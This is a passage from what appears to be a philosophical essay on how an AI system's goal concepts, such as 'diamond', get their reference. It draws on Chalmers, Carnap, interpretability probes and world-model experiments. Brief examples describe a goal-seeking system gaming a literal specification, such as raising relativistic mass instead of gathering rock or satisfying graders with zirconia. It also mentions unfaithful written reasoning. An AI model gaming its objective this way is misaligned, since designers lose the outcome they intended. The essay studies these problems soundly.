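Functionalism about space also supports Chalmers' answer to Descartes' question of how people could know that an evil demon was not deceiving them about everything. Modern versions of the question replace the demon with a computer simulation. Chalmers (2018), in *Structuralism as a response to skepticism*, argues that someone who has spent her whole life in a simulation has mostly true beliefs. Many philosophers assume that she is wrong about nearly everything, because, for example, there is no table in front of her when she believes there is one.

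The argument starts from structuralism, the view that physical things are whatever plays a certain structural role. A table holds up cups, blocks a person's way and breaks under enough weight. In a detailed simulation, some data structure inside the computer plays the corresponding role. When the simulated weight on it grows too large, the program changes the data structure's state, which makes the simulated cups fall. If being a table means playing such a role, the data structure is a table. The woman is mistaken only about what tables ultimately consist of, as people were before they knew about atoms.

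The argument needs spatial functionalism, because a table also has a shape. A primitivist could object that nothing inside the computer is flat in the way a table is flat. The argument also needs the computer to contain real causal connections. In a film, a cup falls when a table breaks, but no frame causes the next one, so structuralism does not imply that there is a table on the film.

If the argument works, the simulation scenario for "diamond" is less of an open question than it first seemed, because the mined stones fill the diamond role. A system that learned it was in a simulation should therefore go on making more of them. A less welcome consequence is that a system trained in a simulated world might tie "diamond" to the data structures it encountered in training and treat real stones as a foreign material. This is another reason to fix the word's reference by the stones the designers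 know.

### Empty roles and rival candidates

Sometimes nothing fills the old role. In 1859 Leverrier, who had predicted Neptune, proposed another planet to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades. In 1915 Einstein's theory of gravitation explained the drift without any planet. Curved spacetime causes the drift, but it is not a planet and cannot be photographed.

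A system with the goal of photographing Vulcan should therefore conclude that Vulcan does not exist. But if it just maximizes expected utility, it will act on the few improbable hypotheses in which Vulcan does exist, as Yudkowsky's diamond agent did with indivisible carbon. The structural description lets the system correctly recognize that nothing fills Vulcan's role, but it does not determine what the system should do next, so designers need to specify that separately.

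At other times, two things fill the role equally well. In Newton's physics, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same at any speed. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Momentum is relativistic mass times velocity, but relativistic mass grows with speed, while rest mass stays the same. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about which of the two Newton's word "mass" referred to.

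Suppose designers who know only Newton's physics tell a system to gather as much mass as possible in a storage ring in space. The system collects 100 tonnes of rock and then discovers relativity. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 1 / √(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 times rest mass. The system could therefore raise the rock's relativistic mass to 125 tonnes by spinning it around the ring at that speed, without collecting any more. Its designers almost certainly wanted more rock, but neither of Newton's two laws provides a basis for preferring rest mass. A structural role that includes the designers' purpose, such as having material to build with, would favour rest mass.

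deRosset's caloric fluid is a related problem, since there the base leaves open whether a better candidate exists. With mass, the reasoner knows everything about both candidates and still has no reason to choose.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

To find what fills a role, a system needs a world model that contains the relevant structure. Accurate predictions do not guarantee this. Around 1600, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions without knowing about forces. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also covers falling apples and tides:

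*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would make the same step. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million parameters, and the data came to 20 billion tokens, the units in which it received the coordinates. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

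They then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small amount of new data. In one test, they created 100 small datasets whose answers depended on Newtonian quantities such as relative position and velocity. A network that relied on these quantities should have treated physically similar situations alike, but this one often gave different answers for similar situations and similar answers for very different ones.

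In another test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to work out which law its answers followed. The search found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five laws were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. For comparison, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

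A smaller test used the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the full path of a planet in each of five solar systems and ten true force values per system, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the remaining points were poor. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

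Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the board game Othello. The networks' top choices were almost always legal moves, but the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This suggests that a network can predict well without the right structure because it can keep just the distinctions its training task requires. Similarly, if a system's training never required it to distinguish diamonds from look-alikes, its model might contain something that fills the role of "clear, hard stone" but nothing that fills the role of "diamond".

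### Replies from 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute distances, let alone forces.

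They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes recovered the force better than the dimensions of the ellipse, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999.

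The reason lies in Newton's mechanics. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

*x*(next) ≈ 2*x*(now) − *x*(previous) + *a* Δ*t*²,

where *a* is the acceleration, which depends on the force. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network has to estimate the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit the curve and continue it.

These experiments were easier than the original one, since every planet orbited a sun of the same strength and the force depended only on position. The networks with longer histories made better predictions, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Developers who train for accuracy may therefore end up with Kepler's model rather than Newton's. On an undisturbed orbit the difference does not matter, because an ideal reasoner could derive the force from the ellipse. But if another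 star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse and the derivation would fail. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian networks would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the measurement instead. Fine-tuning changes the network, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning removed information about speed and distance and left the network relying on constants such as mass. Linear probes on the unaltered network recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, even on unfamiliar data, whereas methods that altered the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Fine-tuning can also hide a failure. In a simulated supernova, it gave accurate energy estimates although the original network had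 predicted the explosion badly.

But a successful probe shows only that information is present. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether networks use it. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's motion and found that a probe could read off the pendulum's energy perfectly. They then replaced the energy value in the network's internal activity with one from a different state. The network's prediction of the next state hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the output was −0.01. When they attached a new output layer, trained to predict how far the pendulum would swing, the correlation rose to 0.97. For a planet's orbit, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.39.

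Liao and Cao measured energy rather than force, and a network can predict the next position without using energy. They also note that a network may store several copies of a quantity. If it does, overwriting one copy would understate how much the network uses that quantity. Their results therefore do not refute Internò and colleagues. But designers who find "energy" or "diamond" with a probe still have to check whether the system's predictions and choices depend on what they found.

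Larger physical models also give mixed results. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares five network architectures on eight kinds of physical dynamics and 25 test conditions. Performance depended heavily on the conditions, and neither larger models nor more complex data reliably fixed the weaknesses. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), video models trained only to predict pixels reproduced physical laws to varying degrees.

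This unevenness is a problem for a goal defined by a structural role. If a system's model is like Vafa and colleagues' network, one internal quantity may fill the role of "mass" in familiar conditions and another elsewhere, even though the world's physics has not changed.

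## Whether learned representations have primary intensions

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a trained network processes text about diamonds or pictures of them. The pattern is a vector, a list of numbers recording how active certain units are. If the network's goal depends on this vector, its designers need to know what the vector would pick out as diamond in worlds the network has never encountered, such as the one where every mined stone is a look-alike. A primary intension would specify this. But Chalmers defines primary intensions by what a subject could know a priori, and a vector is not a subject that can know things or have reasons for believing them.

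The difficulty is that only something capable of justification can meet the definition. The network as a whole is a better candidate than one of its vectors, but it may work out that a stone is a diamond much as a pocket calculator works out a sum, without any justification for the result. Having learned everything from data is not the obstacle, since people learn the word "bachelor" from experience and can still know a priori that bachelors are unmarried.

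Designers could instead derive the network's intensions from its dispositions, look for norms that apply to its inferences, accept states weaker than knowledge, or treat its words as getting their meanings from human speakers.

### Carnap's robot

In "Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages" (1955), Carnap proposed asking speakers about described cases, and he relied on their dispositions to respond. He applied the same idea to an imaginary robot with three inputs. One lets it look at an object, another takes a description of a kind of object, and the third takes a word. The robot answers "yes", "no" or "undecided" when asked whether the word applies. An investigator could question it about many cases, as a linguist would question a person, but if she has the robot's blueprint, she can calculate its answers without asking. The word's intension includes the cases to which the robot would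 say yes and excludes those to which it would say no. The rest form a zone of vagueness.

This procedure doesn't require the robot to know or justify anything. It also suits modern networks, many of which accept both pictures and descriptions. Their developers have the complete specification and can run as many copies as they like, although nobody can yet work out from a large network's weights a general rule for when it would output "diamond".

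On a simple reading of Carnap's proposal, the robot can never misapply a word. Suppose it says "diamond" when it sees cubic zirconia, a cheap synthetic stone that looks like diamond. Zirconia then belongs to the intension of its word. If it were told to fill a vault with diamonds and used zirconia, it would have done what it was told, by its own concept of diamond. Chalmers idealizes human speakers to remove such errors, as with the woman who always got the same sum wrong.

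For a network, idealizing could mean letting it reason for longer before it answers, giving it the stone's density, or taking the most common answer from a hundred runs. These methods may give different verdicts, so someone has to choose among the methods. Training a larger version would produce a different network with its own dispositions. Saul Kripke similarly questioned whether there is any fact about what a speaker would say if her mental capacities were vastly greater. Chalmers is somewhat more optimistic, but he sets this version of the theory aside.

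Kripke also argued that dispositions cannot determine what "plus" means. Suppose a network adds numbers of up to 20 digits correctly and usually gets longer sums wrong. Its answers are compatible with "plus" meaning addition, in which case it makes mistakes, or some other function that it computes perfectly. Chalmers replies that addition can be defined in terms of whole numbers and the relation of being the next number. If the network's concepts of these already have fixed content, its "plus" can mean addition even for sums it gets wrong. But those more basic concepts must then get their content in some other way.

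### Two tiers of concepts

Inferentialism is the view that a concept gets its content from its inferential role. Its best example is "and", since anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B", seems to mean *and*. Its obvious weakness as a theory of all concepts is that inferences connect representations with one another and not with the world. Suppose a network infers that rubies are gems, that diamonds are gems and that no stone is both a ruby and a diamond. If we reinterpret its word "ruby" as referring to diamonds and "diamond" as referring to rubies, all three inferences are still correct. But if the network also infers that rubies are red, and its word "red" already refers to red things, the swap makes that inference incorrect.

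Chalmers therefore divides concepts into two tiers. Most concepts get their content from their inferential roles in relation to a small first tier, which gets its content in some other way. He calls this view anchored inferentialism in his lecture slides *Two-Dimensionalism and Inferentialism*. He suggests that some of the first-tier concepts, or anchors, are concepts of things we are directly acquainted with, such as colours, experiences and ourselves. Others are structural concepts such as number, law and cause, which may have inferential roles distinctive enough to identify them.

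A few concepts anchored in perception can be enough to represent things far beyond it. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers discusses a worry raised by the philosopher Robbie Williams, that perception gives content only to thoughts about things within range of the senses. Chalmers answers that even if that range is 100 metres, someone who can see that two things are a metre apart can think of a chain of such distances, and so of an object 200 metres away. By the same reasoning, a network whose cameras gave it a concept of length could represent the spacing of atoms in a crystal as a tiny fraction of a metre.

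To find the primary intension of a concept in the second tier, Chalmers collects the relevant inferences that the subject is disposed to make. Some are conclusive, and the intension must make these preserve truth in every scenario. Others are defeasible, meaning that further information can override them, and the intension should make these preserve truth in as many scenarios as possible. Suppose a network is disposed to make two inferences about diamonds:

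- A (defeasible): if a stone is hard and clear, it is a diamond.
- B (conclusive): if a stone is hard and clear but has a different atomic structure from the stones people learned the word from, it is not a diamond.

The table compares three possible intensions.

| "Diamond" applies to | Does A preserve truth? | Does B preserve truth? |
|---|---|---|
| all hard, clear stones | Always | Not where there are stones with a different structure |
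| hard, clear stones with the same structure as the original ones | Except where there are stones with a different structure | Always |
| nothing | Not where there are hard, clear stones | Always |

B rules out the first intension, and A favours the second over the third. If the network calls a piece of zirconia a diamond because it has seen only that the stone is hard and clear, it has made a mistake. It relied on A without the information about atomic structure that B requires. So this theory, unlike the simple reading of Carnap, allows a system to misapply its own concept. Chalmers also needs a way of measuring sets of scenarios to say what "as many scenarios as possible" means, and he leaves that for later work.

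### What sets the norms for a network

In the example, A and B were the relevant inferences by stipulation. A real network would also infer that diamonds are expensive, but that inference should not affect what counts as a diamond. Chalmers counts only a priori inferences, and he considers two accounts of which inferences are a priori.

On the normative account, the relevant inferences are those that a subject ideally *should* make by a priori reasoning, whether or not she does. This fits Chalmers's definition of primary intensions but seems circular. Whether someone should infer "this is a diamond" from a description presumably depends on what "diamond" means to her, so the norm cannot also give the word its meaning. Chalmers finds this objection plausible and does not pursue the normative account.

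Chalmers's slides list four possible sources for the norms, and each is problematic for a network. The norms might come from how inferences feel to the subject, but nobody knows whether networks feel anything. They might be basic facts with no further explanation, but designers could not measure those. They might come from an account of rationality in purely natural terms, but he says elsewhere that giving one is a huge task in itself. Or they might come from the subject's dispositions, which would be a return to Carnap's approach.

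A network's training objective seems to give it another source of norms, which people lack, but these norms can favour errors. If a network should make whatever inferences training rewarded, then one trained to predict text should predict common errors as well as truths. If human graders reward a network for identifying diamonds but cannot tell them from zirconia, the norm will be to say "diamond" whenever a stone would look like one to the graders. Training also gives no rewards in situations that never came up, which are the situations for which designers want a primary intension.

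The dispositional account avoids the circle by appealing to a psychological mark of a priori inferences. Christopher Peacocke suggests that a subject finds them compelling without relying on any further premise. Another candidate is that she would never give them up. Researchers could look for counterparts in a network. For example, they could remove what it has learned about the gem trade and check whether it still infers from a stone's structure that the stone is a diamond, or they could measure how much further training it takes to remove the inference. Neither test would be reliable. "Paris is the capital of France" may be harder to train out of a network than any truth of meaning, simply because the sentence was so common in its training data.

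Chalmers admits that people, too, may find some empirical inferences compelling and never revise them. He calls the search for better marks an open research programme and is "far from entirely confident" that the dispositional account can succeed. He intends the account only as a sufficient condition for mastering a concept, so a network that failed it might still have a concept of diamond.

The account does not require a network to have good values. On Williams's theory, a subject has whatever thoughts make her most rational, and rationality includes morality. Chalmers prefers to assign the contents that make her inferences preserve truth. He observes that we can easily imagine and interpret someone with no morals, but can hardly make sense of someone who rejects the simplest deductions. If he is right, a network with terrible goals could still have a definite concept of diamond, or of harm.

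### States weaker than knowledge

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows how designers might manage without knowledge. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot outside. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, since one system may represent that an earthquake has happened while another may have an earthquake as a goal. Because people disagree about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers introduces generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70 degrees without believing or desiring anything.

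Supposition is one of the attitudes on his list, which suggests a weaker substitute for a primary intension, although he does not propose it. A network would have this substitute for a sentence S if, whenever it supposed a description D of a scenario, it entered a state representing S as true, false or indeterminate. The substitute drops the requirement that the verdict on S be a priori, so the network could rely on background information that is false in the scenario, like the jeweller whose judgments were correct only in towns where no shop sold topaz.

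Chalmers uses two principles that most theories of mental content share to determine what a state represents. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it carries information about under the relevant conditions. For example, neurons that fire in response to edges of a certain orientation represent those edges. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on how it affects later processing and behaviour. Many theories now combine the two, because the information principle works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy than for perception, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open.

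Probes test whether a network's internal activity contains certain information, and interventions test whether the network uses it. In a 2023 experiment that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. Using probes, they could tell from its internal activity whether, for example, there was a black piece on the square e4. They then changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, and the network's moves became more appropriate to the changed board. Chalmers takes this as better evidence than a probe alone that the network represents the board. The experiment does not show that the representation is complete, and the Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues studied tended to confuse some boards.

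A vector for "diamond" also does not, by itself, represent that *this stone* is a diamond. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues addressed this problem for short texts about people and places. One probe identified names, another countries, and a third identified which name the network had bound to which country. Together the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Designers would need something similar to find out which stones a system had classified as diamonds.

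Researchers at Anthropic used another method in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-encode the model's internal activity with 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognizable meaning, as judged by Claude itself. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified its activity, Claude kept talking about the bridge. The unit therefore does well on both information and use. But other bridges can activate it too. One could say that it represents the Golden Gate Bridge and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents a vaguer category of famous bridges and is usually right. The same question arose for Carnap's robot with zirconia, and neither principle answers it unless we also decide which conditions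 are relevant.

### Borrowed meanings

People often use words they could not apply correctly by themselves. In an example from Tyler Burge, a man thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, but his word "arthritis" still means what it means to doctors, since he defers to them. If a language model can defer in this way, its word "diamond" means what English speakers mean by it, even if the model itself has no a priori knowledge of what diamonds are.

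Deferential concepts can have primary intensions. Chalmers suggests that a deferential speaker is disposed to infer from "x has arthritis" that x has the disease her community calls "arthritis". This disposition gives her concept a primary intension that picks out a disease partly by how her community uses the word. Leverrier's wife had such a concept of Neptune, and so would a system that had to ask gemmologists what counts as a diamond.

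Deference works better for words than for the vectors that guide a system's actions. Suppose a system uses "diamond" with its ordinary meaning but chooses stones with an internal vector that responds to sparkle. It could sincerely defer to gemmologists in conversation and still choose cubic zirconia. Designers would have to check that the gemmologists' corrections change both the vector and the system's choices.

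Some critics think a language model cannot borrow meanings because it has never seen or touched anything. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, replies by imagining a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental images. Such a being seems conceivable, and he argues that we should accept it as possible unless something shows otherwise. He considers several theories that might rule it out, such as that concepts consist partly of sensory experience, or that thought depends on the body or the environment. For each theory, he finds good support for the claim that some thinking is like this but little for the claim that all thinking is. For instance, it is hard to see why thinking that two plus two is four should require the senses.

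A pure thinker could have concepts of number, logic, cause, law and itself. It could suppose that there are quantities standing in certain lawful relations, much like a Ramsey sentence for physics. It could not fully grasp red or pain, although it might know their structure, such as how colours are arranged by similarity. It would also lack the concept of water, because that seems to require some causal connection with water.

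Language can supply the connection. Chalmers next imagines a pure thinker that can also receive and produce text. If it reads enough sentences about Barack Obama, it can think about him, just as people who know him only from newspapers can. If it has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, its word "water" refers to H₂O and its duplicate's to XYZ, because the texts they received trace back to different liquids. Its sensory concepts are still limited. It could use the word "red" knowledgeably, as Mary could in her black-and-white room, but it would only partially understand the word.

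These conclusions are about what a lack of senses rules out, and Chalmers does not claim that existing language models think. He also cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which models trained only on text arranged colours internally in almost the same way as models that also processed images. So a text-only system could have most of what it needs for "diamond", though probably not for "pain". Many current systems process images and sound, but Chalmers leaves open whether that counts as sensing.

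### The dispute over meaningless outputs

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that language models can borrow meanings. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window." If she thinks she sees an animal but it is really a piece of sports equipment, most people would judge that she said something false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the equipment. Her intention therefore helps determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. The intention can be implicit rather than consciously planned, and Sita has one if her thought about an animal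 explains why she said "bat".

They give several reasons to think that a model lacks even implicit intentions. The software that divides text into tokens ignores the boundaries between meaningful units. The model assigns "bat" the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to equipment. The model is trained only to predict the next token, and the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the model indicates that its data are language.

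The argument about vectors is weaker than it looks. A transformer starts with one vector for each token, but its later layers change that vector according to the surrounding text, so the vectors for "bat" in a story about caves and in a report on a cricket match differ. And if an implicit intention is an internal representation that explains what a speaker says, the intervention experiments are relevant, such as the one in which amplifying one unit made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that the unit represents only patterns of tokens, but they would need to show why the evidence favours that interpretation.

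Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the appeal to deference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a model's words refer because the texts it learned from have a history of meaningful use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To borrow a reference, a speaker has to intend to keep it. This is a good objection to the view that exposure to a word is enough for reference. But a weak disposition to follow common usage might be enough, and designers could test for it by correcting a model's use of a word and seeing whether it adjusts.

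One objection to inferentialism is that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as the rules for "and". The circuit gives an output only when both inputs are on, but it does not mean *and*, because its inputs are not propositions. Chalmers' anchors help with "ruby" and "diamond", but he suggests that structural concepts such as "and" may get their content from their inferential role alone, so the objection still applies to them.

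If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's outputs are still useful. They compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence, which a passer-by will read as if someone had written it. They call meaning that readers supply in this way ersatz meaning, and they accept that people can learn truths by supplying it to a model's outputs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that there are no intentions and therefore no meaning, whereas Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue from understanding to intentions. Their first premise is the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Their second premise is a series of links between mental states. Whatever understands a question knows what the words mean, whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it. Answering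 is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

They defend the starting point by comparison with people. We find out that a student knows French history by asking her questions, without examining her brain or settling on a theory of mind. They also deny that "it predicts the next word" implies "it only predicts the next word", since a banknote is dyed cotton and linen but is not *only* that. This does not refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who give reasons to think that something necessary for meaning is missing.

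The dispute is about whether "it understood my question" is an observation or an interpretation that we supply. We have a further reason to trust the observation about the student, because she has the same kind of brain as we do and learned the language as we did. We lack that reason with a model, so evidence about its internal workings should count for more than Cappelen and Dever allow.

Neither answer is enough for designers. A system whose words had only ersatz meaning could still fill a vault with stones, and its dispositions would determine which ones. Even if ChatGPT knows that diamonds are made of carbon, as Cappelen and Dever's argument suggests, it does not follow that its concept determines what would count as a diamond in a world where all the mined stones are something else. Cappelen and Dever also allow that a model may have some thoughts with contents radically different from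 any of ours.

### Reasoning from a supposition

To have even the weak substitute for a primary intension, a network must be able to reason from a description that contradicts what it has learned. Chemistry books repeatedly state that diamonds are carbon. In the look-alike scenario, a system trained on those books must disregard this and infer from the description what the mined stones are.

Some experiments have changed what a model represents and examined the consequences. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the model's activity for the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activity one place at a time to see which places brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, restoring a middle layer had the largest effect. When they altered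 that layer so that the model answered "Rome", it also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower.

Chalmers notes that the change did not spread everywhere. When prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who supposed that the tower was in Rome would immediately conclude that Rome has a tower by that name. GPT-J dates from 2021 and is far less capable than current models, so the failure is weak evidence about what they can do. But it shows that drawing a few correct consequences from a proposition is not enough to establish that a model has adopted it.

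Kenneth Li and colleagues' Othello experiment comes closer to testing a supposition, because some of the boards they imposed by changing the network's internal representation could not have arisen in any legal game. The network had never encountered such positions in training, yet its moves generally followed the changed board.

In both experiments, however, the researchers replaced one representation with another. A person can suppose that diamonds are not carbon while still believing that they are. If a system could consider the look-alike scenario only by coming to believe it, asking it about hypothetical cases might change what it later made.

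The methods that Chalmers reviews are not designed to detect this difference. Probes apply most naturally to states like belief, and he sees no obvious way to extend them to other attitudes. The word "suppose" in a model's written reasoning is not reliable evidence either, because a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues indicated that such reasoning is often inaccurate about why the model gave its answer. Chalmers hopes for "thought logging", which would record all of a system's important attitudes over time. In his sample log, a chess program has a credence of 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. A similar entry for the conditional "if the mined stones are the look-alike, they are diamonds" would give designers part of the concept's intension directly.

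Until such records exist, designers could combine the available methods. They could ask a system to suppose that chemists have found another element in every stone ever mined as a diamond, and ask which stones are diamonds. They could then ask an ordinary question about diamonds to check that the system still believes they are carbon. Next, they could change its internal representation of the supposed element without changing the rest of the text. If its answer about which stones are diamonds depends on the supposition, that answer should change when the new element matters to the case and otherwise stay the same.

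Success on the look-alike case would prove little, because philosophers have written about Twin Earth for fifty years, and a model trained on their work could give the right verdict by treating "diamond" like "water" in a familiar example. The test needs substances and histories that nobody has written about, with several versions of each case that differ in a single fact.

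## What language models' judgments on described cases reveal about concepts

A test that uses unfamiliar substances and changes one fact at a time is a version of a questionnaire that Carnap designed for human speakers. Researchers have put many cases to language models, though more often about belief, intention and morality than about substances. Their results suggest that a model's judgment can depend on how the question is phrased, or on how developers trained the model to talk to users, as well as on the concept.

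### Carnap's questionnaire

In an example from Carnap, a linguist wants to find out what Karl, a German speaker, means by "Pferd". One dictionary could translate the word as "horse" and another as "horse or unicorn". Karl's answers about every animal on Earth would fit both translations, because there are no unicorns. So the linguist describes an animal like a horse but with a single horn in the middle of its forehead, and asks Karl whether he would call it a Pferd. If he would, the second translation is better.

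The linguist starts with something Karl calls a Pferd and varies its size, shape and colour to find out how far each can change before he stops using the word. The linguist asks Karl to consider even cases he thinks a law of nature rules out. Carnap expected ordinary people to manage this, since they already talk about plans, dreams and fairy tales.

Sometimes Karl will have no answer. He can easily tell human beings from the other animals alive today, but he may not know whether "Mensch" applies to a creature halfway between a man and a hawk. Carnap called this intensional vagueness and thought it did not bother people because such cases have little practical importance. They could matter a great deal for an AI system that may one day create unusual cases itself.

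### A version for language models

The following protocol adapts Carnap's procedure to a language model and the word "diamond". Its details are inferred from his method.

Each description covers a stone's hardness and appearance, which atoms it contains and how they are arranged. It also covers which stones people mined, cut and sold, but it doesn't classify any stone as a diamond. Carnap likewise required descriptions for his robot to leave out the word under test. The description may still have to *mention* the word, because what the word refers to depends on which stones people learned it from. For example, it can include "People called these stones 'diamonds'", which leaves open whether they were right about a particular stone.

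Suppose the tester varies three features: whether a stone has the same atomic structure as the stones people learned the word from, whether it comes from a mine or a laboratory, and whether it is clear or black. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so she writes eight descriptions that are otherwise identical. She puts each to the model 50 times, in a new conversation each time, and allows the answers "yes", "no" and "undecided". The effect of a feature is

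(average share of "yes" with the feature) − (average share of "yes" without it).

If the model answers yes in 94 per cent of runs for stones with the original structure and in 10 per cent for the others, structure has an effect of 84 percentage points. If the figures are 53 per cent for mined stones and 51 per cent for laboratory stones, origin has an effect of only 2 points. The tester also has to look at the eight results separately, because an average can obscure an effect that occurs only in some combinations. For example, origin might affect the model's answers only for black stones.

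A model that says yes in 30 of 50 runs may not have a credence of 0.6. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have credences, but warn that the techniques researchers use to measure them may not track the truth, in which case most reported values would be false. Fifty runs also measure how much one model's output varies, not how much fifty people's answers differ. They are like asking one person the same question fifty times and erasing their memory in between.

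### How far people agree

A tester needs human verdicts to compare with the model's. Chalmers writes that others "overwhelmingly agreed" with Gettier that his cases were not cases of knowledge, but they were mostly philosophers. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked students about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob concludes that Jill drives an American car. He is unaware that a thief has taken the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About three quarters of the students with a Western background said that Bob only believes Jill drives an American car. More than half of those with an East Asian background said that he really knows it.

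The East Asian group was small, and researchers who repeated the study did not find the difference. In 2017 Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all tended to deny knowledge in Gettier cases.

People agree less about Kripke's story in which Gödel stole his proof from Schmidt. In 2004 Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich gave students two stories of this kind and counted how often they gave the answer Kripke expected, that the name refers to the thief. The average was 1.13 out of 2 for American students and 0.63 for students in Hong Kong. Later experimenters changed how often people gave Kripke's answer by making it clearer whose point of view the question was about.

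A model's answer that Bob knows what Jill drives differs from most people's answer. There is no such consensus about the Gödel case, even within the United States, so a tester who scores a model against "the human answer" is scoring it against one group's answer.

### Knowledge and belief

James Zou, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested language models on the concepts of knowledge and belief, using simpler questions than Gettier's. Their benchmark, KaBLE, contains 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and according to Stanford University (2025) they gave it to 24 models. Some questions concern people who believe something false. If a user writes that she believes diamonds are a kind of glass, and then asks whether she believes this, the correct answer is yes.

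Language models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user wrote "I believe that...", according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). They tended to correct the user's mistake instead of answering the question. When the sentence began "Mary believes that...", accuracy was only 1.6 per cent lower for false beliefs than for true ones. For older models, the drop was 38.6 per cent with "I believe that..." and 15.5 per cent with "Mary believes that...".

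Both versions involve the same concept of belief. The newer models were almost as accurate about Mary's false beliefs as about her true ones, so they do not seem to assume that a belief must be true. They probably had trouble with the first-person version because developers train chat assistants to correct users' factual mistakes, and here the models corrected the user instead of answering the question. A tester who had used only first-person questions could easily have concluded that the models had a defective concept of belief.

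An earlier version of the research, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), reports average accuracy of 80.7 per cent on third-person tasks and 54.4 per cent on first-person ones. It also reports that the models did not reliably treat knowledge as requiring truth, although nobody can know that diamonds are glass if they are not. This failure is harder to explain as politeness or pedantry. A model with this weakness could still give the standard verdict on a Gettier case, but the verdict would be poor evidence that it had the ordinary concept of knowledge.

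### Intentional action

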